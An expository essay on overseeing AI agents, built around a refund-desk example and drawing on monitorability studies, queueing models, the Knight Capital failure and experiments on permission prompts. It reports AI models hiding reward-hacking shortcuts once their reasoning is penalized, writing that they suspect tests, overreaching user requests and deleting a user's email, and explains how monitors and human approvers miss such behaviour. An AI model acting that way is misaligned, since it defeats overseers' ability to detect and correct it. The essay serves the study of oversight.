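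Li and colleagues distinguish whether a model's reasoning reflects its computation from whether a monitor can use that reasoning to detect a problem. In their code-checking study, a jury of three AI models rated DeepSeek-14B's analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. They chose the right rating 42 per cent of the time, but would have been right 53 per cent of the time if they had rated every analysis "correct". Across three models' work, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

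One analysis included the false claim that hidden markers in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory to copy it. The claim was false because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same marker. The jury unanimously accepted it, but two human reviewers rejected it. The reasoning was fully visible and the jury had the reference answer, so better access would not have solved the problem.

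More text can also make a monitor worse. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of what an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had done in a simulation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 per cent of the records containing violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the difference. The institute warned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots, and plausible justifications may also have misled the monitor. The result is hard to generalize, but together with the improvement from 60 to 95 per cent it shows that the value of written reasoning depends heavily on the task and the reader.

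An admission in an agent's written reasoning is therefore better evidence than the absence of one. A retailer has good reason to investigate if an agent writes that it will ignore a customer to protect its score, but learns much less if the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

### Whether the reasoning will stay readable

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, the text must be readable, it must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the text must add information beyond a record of the model's actions. They found that none of the three leading American developers reported on all five.

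The first condition has become less secure. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well its written reasoning could support monitoring, and that it could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but said its reasoning remained legible and informative.

A model that writes out its reasoning can still mislead a supervisor if it can control what it writes. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on tests in which researchers told more than 13 models to reason in a particular way, for example without using the word "chromosome" when answering a genetics question. Most succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 used the banned word "XOR", wrote that this was a mistake, and then used the word four more times.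 The researchers also found that a common form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, reduced this control more than tenfold.

Eight months later, OpenAI had a less encouraging result. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control over the reasoning, and that models do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text. Both are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but the study concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The two studies' findings differ on the effect of reinforcement learning, so a retailer should not assume that a test of last year's model applies to this year's.

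Many companies will not see the original text, because developers have reason to keep it from competitors, who could train their own models on it. Developers may provide a summary instead. Li and colleagues note that a summary can remove the hesitations and corrections that would help a reader judge how confident the model was, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### When training penalizes the reasoning

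Supervisors can also damage the evidence by acting on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

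According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. A supervisor who counted the model's mentions of shortcuts would therefore have thought that cheating had fallen sharply while it was probably rising. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, the number the model did not mention rose from 112 to about 459.

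Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the silence. In OpenAI's 2025 research, penalizing the reasoning similarly eliminated talk of cheating from the text, but it also reduced the cheating without stopping it. Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful.

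Ouchi wrote that an organization cannot measure its employees without somehow affecting them. The Google run resembles an office where a manager punishes clerks for admitting mistakes in their reports. The clerks admit fewer mistakes but keep making them, so the manager loses her best way of finding them.

The two cases have different causes. Ouchi's employees react because they resent being measured, while the model in Google's run changed because training altered its weights in response to a penalty. A person can read an agent's reasoning every day without changing the model, as long as nobody trains it on what the reader finds. Google could also compare two runs that differed in whether the training process had access to the reasoning, but a company cannot restart its workforce to find out how the staff would have behaved without a monitoring scheme.

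Even so, models do react to observation. In the tests that The Decoder described, models controlled their reasoning slightly better, by up to four percentage points, when they were told about monitoring. Exame reports that six models in an OpenAI study wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one evaluation. The range was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in the episodes that researchers analysed from real use of OpenAI's programming agent. A written suspicion does not prove that a model changed its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

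A retailer could also repeat Google's accident without training a model itself. Suppose its auditors give low marks to any refund whose written explanation relies on an irrelevant detail, and the supplier trains the next version of the agents on those marks. The marks would improve whether the agents learned to ignore the detail or just to leave it out of the explanation. To tell the difference, the retailer would have to change the detail in some test requests and see whether the agents still paid the refund.

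## Speed, volume and the cost of late supervision

While a supervisor reviews one refund, the agents keep paying others. When 1,200 requests arrive every hour, she has much less time than the foreman in Ouchi's warehouse. Whether she can correct the agents soon enough depends on how fast the work arrives, how quickly harm builds up and whether anyone can undo it.

### How many reviewers full review takes

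Suppose the retailer wants a person to check every refund decision, and that a quick check takes 45 seconds, a quarter of the time needed to read a full log. The load on the reviewers is the amount of work that arrives divided by the amount they can do:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda s}{c}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of decisions arriving per hour, $s$ is the number of hours one review takes, and $c$ is the number of reviewers on duty. The agents create 15 hours of review work every hour, so 15 reviewers have a load of exactly 1 and never get a break. Keeping 15 people on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 2,520 hours, or 63 employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for illness or holidays.

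While the load is above 1, the backlog keeps growing. If 1,200 decisions arrive each hour and a reviewer can check 80, a team of 14 falls behind by 80 an hour, or 1,920 a day. The backlog tends to grow even when the load is exactly 1, because decisions arrive unevenly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of agents can fail.

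Adding a sixteenth reviewer greatly shortens the wait for human review. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, estimates this wait with a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and varying review times. With 16 reviewers, the formula gives an average wait of about 33 seconds, but the team would have little spare capacity. If requests doubled for two hours after a holiday, 2,240 decisions would be waiting at the end of the rush, and the team would need another 28 hours to catch up.

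The retailer could protect its reviewers by limiting how many decisions enter their queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, proves that a cap on review time per period bounds the reviewers' workload but doesn't by itself bound the backlog. If demand grows at a steady rate and the staff does not, the share of cases that people review must fall towards zero. With 20 per cent more requests each year, a team that could review everything today could review only 40 per cent in five years.

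Reviewers could also work faster, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that giving every action the same review makes scrutiny look equal while each case gets less of it. Tired reviewers also make more mistakes, so sending them only some of the cases can be safer than sending them all, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. The remaining option is to slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, which gives up some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

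Full review is still practical at this refund desk. It takes 63 employees, while settling every request by hand, at five minutes each, would take 420. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models workflows where people review AI's drafts, points out that this comparison should include the time staff spend repairing errors that escape review. If each repair takes 30 minutes, the agents save labour as long as fewer than about one decision in seven needs repair. But review work, like the work on exceptions, grows with the agents' output. If the agents became ten times as fast and had enough requests to fill their time, the retailer would need 630 reviewers.

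### What a sample can find

The retailer could instead review a random sample. If reviewers check a share $p$ of the decisions, and notice a bad decision with probability $q$ when they see one, their chance of catching at least one of $k$ bad decisions is

$$1-(1-pq)^k$$

If one reviewer checks 5 per cent of decisions, which takes 45 minutes of every hour, and notices four out of five bad ones among those she checks, her chance of catching any particular bad decision is 4 per cent. Real reviewers may notice far fewer.

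The reviewer's sample is large enough to find an error that keeps recurring. The programmer who counted the return period from the wrong date caused 576 wrongful refusals a day, or 24 an hour. The reviewer has a 62 per cent chance of catching at least one of these within an hour and a 95 per cent chance within three hours. In this respect, sampling works better for software than for clerks, because a faulty program usually makes the same mistake many times. But if an agent pays a single fraudulent claim for 5,000 dollars, the reviewer will probably never see it.

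The formula assumes that the reviewer has a separate chance of noticing each bad decision. This assumption fails when all the errors look correct. An agent that pays whenever a customer writes "arrived broken" leaves a normal log each time, so $q$ is close to zero for all its errors and a larger sample barely helps. The reviewer also has to recognize that an error is part of a pattern. If she only reverses one wrongful refusal, the program will keep making others.

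Reviewers can improve their chances of catching misbehaviour by concentrating on suspicious cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 comparison in which targeted review detected about 15 per cent more misbehaviour than review of everything, with the false-alarm rate held at 1 per cent. It cautions that the figure comes from one experiment at one setting. At the refund desk, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean 288 false alarms a day. If one decision in a thousand were bad, reviewers would see at least ten false alarms for every real one. They could check all the alarms in under four hours, but they might start to assume that every alarm is false.

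### Loss grows until somebody stops it

A sample usually finds an error after the money has gone. If harm occurs at a steady rate $h$, the total loss is

$$L = h\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

Suppose a careless line in the agents' shared prompt makes them pay 24 invalid claims an hour at 40 dollars each, or 960 dollars an hour. The reviewer finds the error after three hours, a manager takes an hour to decide what to do, and an engineer takes half an hour to change the prompt. In those four and a half hours, the retailer loses 4,320 dollars. If the error begins on Friday evening and nobody looks at the sample for 60 hours, the retailer loses 57,600 dollars over the weekend, before anyone starts to fix it.

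A clerk who makes the same mistake but settles only 12 requests an hour pays an invalid claim about once every four hours, so the agents' mistake costs 100 times as much over the same time.

The formula is a simplification. Harm can speed up, such as when customers tell each other which claims succeed, and the retailer may recover some of the money. The formula is still useful because it separates three delays that need different remedies. A better alarm shortens only the first, and a company can lose a lot during the other two.

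### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. In the summer of 2012, it lost more than 460 million dollars from about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, explains what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

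Knight's order router, SMARS, split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once the child orders filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

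In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its employees generally did not read them.

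When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for purchases and sales it had already completed. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had to buy back about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold in others.

Senior employees quickly noticed a large position building up in one account at the opening, but that account combined trades from several sources, so they could not tell where the position was coming from. They also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Technology staff searched for the cause while the router continued to trade. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. The eventual loss averaged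 about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so most of it probably built up after people knew something was wrong.

Knight had controls, but they acted too late or did not cover these orders. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after trades were made. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that employees were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second. A separate price check did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

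Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the endless child orders. It had no firm-wide limit that automatically blocked further orders, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely. Knight already shut down some strategies in one trading group automatically when they exceeded their limits, but it had not applied a similar control to the router.

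### Limits, alerts and a means of stopping

The SEC had already begun to require better controls almost two years before Knight's failure, when it adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Knight had assessed itself and concluded that it complied, but it had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

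The Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker to have controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. The controls must check totals over a short period as well as single orders. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

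The European Union later adopted more detailed rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Traders and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. Firms also need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

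An alert shortens the time it takes to detect a problem and a kill function shortens the time it takes to stop it, but somebody still has to decide to use the kill function. At Knight's average rate of loss, waiting five seconds for an alert would cost about 850,000 dollars, while a ten-minute discussion of what to do would cost about 100 million. A kill function also cannot reverse completed trades. A limit that blocks an order before it leaves the firm avoids the delays in detecting, deciding and stopping, because people have made the decision beforehand, when they have time to think.

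### How well the trading controls work

Supervisors' recent reviews suggest that trading firms have widely adopted these controls but maintain them unevenly. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many firms applied the checks on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit could not leave. But some had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. In certain firms, a few employees had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse, so human review remained a limit even at highly automated firms. The regulator required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

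The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reached a similar conclusion after an EU-wide check. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but the controls' implementation and governance differed widely and were not always robust (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025).

The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists more specific faults. Some firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business or excluded certain types of order, which is how Knight's price check missed the 212 orders. Others raised a limit temporarily without making sure it went back down. The broad permissions that programmers grant to Claude Code carry a similar risk, because an exception made for convenience can stay in place after the reason for it has gone.

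People also override warnings. According to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities $85,000 for several failures. One was that, until July 2025, the firm had no adequate system for documenting and reviewing traders' overrides.

ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A trader can override a soft block, which warns that an order is close to a limit, but must not be able to get around a hard block, even by slicing a large order into small ones. ESMA also expects firms to prevent loops by checking the running total of child orders against the parent order, which would have caught Knight's error.

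These reports are good evidence that an industry can adopt preset limits almost universally. They are weaker evidence of how much harm the limits prevent, because none of them gives the number of bad orders stopped, and FINRA does not give the number of firms with each fault. ESMA wants firms to count how often each limit blocks an order, which would help to measure the harm prevented. The reports also show that people still have to choose the limits, update them, and resist requests to loosen them.

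### Which other tasks allow preset limits

Preset limits suit trading because applying them doesn't require a program to judge whether a trade is wise. Every order has a price and a quantity, and a firm can send all its orders through one gateway that it controls. Adding up the orders exposes some errors that no single order would reveal. Blocking a good order by mistake usually means a missed opportunity, which is small compared with what Knight lost.

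Refunds, purchases of computing power and bulk emails to customers share most of these features. Tasks such as giving medical advice or drafting contracts do not, because the harm depends on what the text means. A program can count the words, but a limit on length will not detect a wrong dose or a clause that signs away a company's rights.

Spending caps, narrow permissions and reversible actions all limit how much harm an AI agent can do before a person judges its work. A cap limits how much the agent can spend, narrow permissions rule out certain actions entirely, and reversibility gives people more time to correct a mistake. These limits have to distinguish far fewer cases than a full set of rules, because they only have to exclude the worst outcomes.

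Suppose the refund agents normally approve 960 of 1,200 requests an hour, at an average of 40 dollars each. That comes to 38,400 dollars an hour, so the retailer sets an hourly cap of 50,000. If a fault like Knight's makes the agents pay the same refunds repeatedly, the cap soon stops them. A rule that total refunds on an order cannot exceed its price would stop them at the first repeat. But if a different fault makes them approve every request, they spend 48,000 dollars an hour and stay under the cap. The 24 invalid claims an hour, which cost 960 dollars, are even harder to see in the total. Lowering the cap to 40,000 dollars would catch agents that approve everything, but it would also block honest customers on a busy day. The retailer still needs sampling to find small, steady losses.

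Narrow permissions do not depend on choosing the right numerical limit. If Summer Yue's agent had been unable to delete email, it could not have emptied her inbox even after losing her instruction to ask first. It would also have been less useful for clearing out old messages. A compromise is to let an agent move messages to a folder that a person empties later, so they can be recovered until then.

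Late supervision can be good enough when people can still undo the action. *SARC* uses the term "reversibility window" for the time within which they can do so without adding to the harm. If the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than this window, a company has to add reviewers, send them fewer cases, block that type of action or refuse it by default. It may also be able to lengthen the window. If the retailer in the earlier example held every refund for 24 hours, a reviewer who found an error after three hours could cancel all the invalid payments. The loss would fall from 4,320 dollars to zero, but every honest customer would wait an extra day.

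Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down a trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions. A refund desk can stop for a night and do little harm beyond annoying some customers, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Its designers therefore need to plan for interruptions before they give anyone a stop button.

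Some actions also cannot be undone, even immediately afterwards, such as when a retailer's agent emails a customer's home address to a stranger. A cap of 100 emails an hour would still allow the first such email. The retailer can forbid its agents to send any addresses, but then they cannot tell a courier where to collect a return. To allow some of these messages and block others, the retailer needs a person or another program to check each one before the agent sends it.

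## People approving an algorithm's actions one by one

The simplest way to have a person review an agent's irreversible actions before they happen is an approval prompt. The agent proposes an email or a payment, the software pauses and displays it, and an employee clicks "approve" or "reject". If she notices a customer's home address in an email to a stranger, she can reject it. But this works only if she is still reading the emails after hundreds of harmless ones.

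### Why attention fades

Suppose one refund decision in a thousand is bad and an employee checks 80 an hour. She checks 640 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and about half of her shifts include no bad ones. If she approved every decision without reading it, she would still be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and her manager would notice only that she worked quickly.

Careful review may not be worth the time. If checking a refund takes 45 seconds and clicking takes 5, careful review adds about 11 hours for each bad decision in the queue. That is too long to spend preventing a bad 40-dollar refund, though it may be worth it to keep a customer's address private. An employee who sees both kinds of decision in the same window, with the same buttons, may treat them alike. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what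 they approve.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem among people who monitored automated industrial plants. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers traditionally made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

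An approval prompt is more like the log than the display. The employee has to respond every 45 seconds, but she can do so without thinking because the response is nearly always the same. A record of 640 clicks therefore proves little beyond her presence at her desk.

Bainbridge saw a more serious irony: a company installs an automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. A refund is easier to check, because a person who takes the time can do it properly.

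But her skill at doing so may fade. Bainbridge noted that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it themselves. The retailer's former refund clerks would probably make good reviewers, but their successors may never have settled a claim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI agents also weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their article is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

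### Automation bias

Even attentive people can defer to a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they follow its bad advice. The report cites evidence of this bias in tasks such as AI-assisted medical diagnosis, but notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

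Automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part in the research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Thirteen studies are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that some of the bias in experiments comes from participants who have no reason to try.

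Even a reviewer who makes an effort may not improve on the machine's decisions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. A person and an AI working together typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but they outperformed either alone when the person was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she knows something the agent does not, as she may about a missing parcel but is less likely to about a broken kettle.

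### How reliability affects monitoring

Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, suggests that people monitor a system worst when its errors are too rare to keep them alert but still common enough to matter. If the refund agents got one decision in five wrong, a reviewer would see an error about every four minutes and would learn to expect them. At one in a thousand, she would see one every 12.5 hours and would probably relax. At one in a million, she would have to work full-time for about six years to see one, and for ordinary refunds it would hardly matter whether she read the decisions.

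Making an agent more accurate can therefore make its reviewer less useful. The retailer could wait to remove the reviewer until the agents make far fewer errors than a skilled clerk, but it doesn't have to treat all refunds alike. It could let the agents pay small, clear claims for broken goods without review and have employees handle claims for missing parcels from the start. The employees would then practise making decisions instead of approving the agents'. The retailer could also let agents grant refunds but never refuse them. This would protect honest customers from wrongful refusals, but it wouldn't keep the retailer from paying dishonest customers.

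Another remedy is for the retailer to add invented bad decisions to the review queue. This might keep reviewers alert, and it would measure how many bad decisions they catch, which the retailer cannot learn from counting approvals. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, but the invented decisions would not change how the agents handle real customers.

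### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

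The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, the classifier that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 per cent. With this many testers, the margin of error for their refusal rate is about two percentage points either way.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. On these figures, a company that adds routine human approval to such a classifier gains almost no safety.

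Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate, since testers missed about 83 per cent even when they were fresh. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the commands at random.

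The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects, had no files to lose, and could reasonably assume that a paid study would not let them cause damage. Research on automation bias suggests that a developer protecting her own company's database would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default in its product at the time, and it chose which tests to run. The classifier's catch rate of 89 per cent has to be weighed against how many harmless commands it blocks, since a program that blocked everything would catch 100 per cent.

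Anthropic found a similar pattern in data from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is also limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

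People can do much better than the testers did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. Nearly four in ten of their prompts were for such actions, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Some of the approvals may not have been due to inattention, because some people probably wanted the extra help. For example, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

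Prompts for coding agents are often much harder to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, which the user can't see in the prompt.

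### Whether fewer, larger decisions restore judgement

According to Anthropic, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. Most commands are safe, so an attentive user would approve most of them too, and the high rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for whole tasks. One possible explanation is that people exercise judgement again when they face fewer and larger decisions.

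The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a plan covers many commands. If a user rejects each prompt with a probability of 3 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that she rejects at least one of 16 is

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

In a task with 16 prompts, a user would then object to at least one as often as she rejects a plan. She may also reject a plan because she prefers a different design, without having spotted a danger. Still, with a plan she can read the agent's approach in ordinary language before it has done any work, when changing course is easy.

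However, the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. If a company approves the plan instead of checking the work, it replaces many weak checks with a single one, made before the agent has done anything that could go wrong.

Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily help either. In Yan's experiment, another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected,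 but Yan did not test this. Yan also assigned some of this group's participants after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Where the checks fall matters as well as how many there are. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled the best times for an agent to stop and ask during a long task. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let each step take $s$ seconds and go wrong with probability $p$, and let a check take $c$ seconds. If the user checks every $k$ steps, checking costs $c/k$ seconds per step. An error spoils about half of the steps since the last check, so redoing them costs about $pks/2$ per step. The total is lowest when

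$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{ps}}$$

If each step takes 20 seconds, each check takes 30 seconds and the error rate is 3 per cent, the user should check every 10 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.03 per cent, she should check every 100 steps.

When 48 people tried the full model's schedule, 39 preferred it to checking only at the end, and they finished their tasks 13.54 per cent faster. But the model minimizes time and assumes a step done wrong can be redone. It therefore suits travel bookings the agent has not yet paid for better than emails it has already sent. My simplified formula is also optimistic in assuming that the user notices every error at the next check.

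People approving larger decisions can also miss errors that they don't think to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the basic tests. Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases, although in 65 they did some checking beyond the required test. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

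Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers caught more faults, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. This hints that success quickly restores trust, but only six people were in the second situation, too few to measure how quickly.

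The rate of successful fixes rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result is still a reason for the retailer to tell reviewers which planted errors they missed.

A single refund is too small to need a plan, so a larger decision at the refund desk would have to cover a group of cases. A manager could review all the day's claims for one model of kettle, or a proposed change in how agents treat missing parcels. Seeing similar cases together would make a repeated mistake easier to notice, but she would still need to open some of the original requests, because a summary could leave out an important detail.

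### From approving to monitoring

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code and how long it worked before stopping, a period called a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

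People with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

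The figures are also consistent with people checking much less. Anthropic reported interruptions for all sessions together, so the extra ones may not have come from the sessions with automatic approval. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. They are also unusual, since the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

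Users may interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. The study does not show how many harmful actions users interrupted in time or how many they missed.

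Developers' own accounts support both readings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions and oversight. Of these, 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52 per cent said they checked the finished work. But 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 21 per cent said they approved requests by default. Even so, 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many therefore seem to save their attention for riskier actions, although people probably overstate how careful they are.

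There is good evidence that experienced users supervise differently, but much weaker evidence that they supervise equally well. Monitoring suits programming because a developer can run tests and undo changes before releasing them. It offers less protection against an action that takes effect immediately. Bainbridge also thought a person could watch effectively for no more than half an hour, and a 45-minute turn is longer than that.

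Requests arrive at the refund desk much too fast for one employee to watch the agents the way a developer watches one program. She needs a way to identify which refunds to check.

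## Software that supervises software

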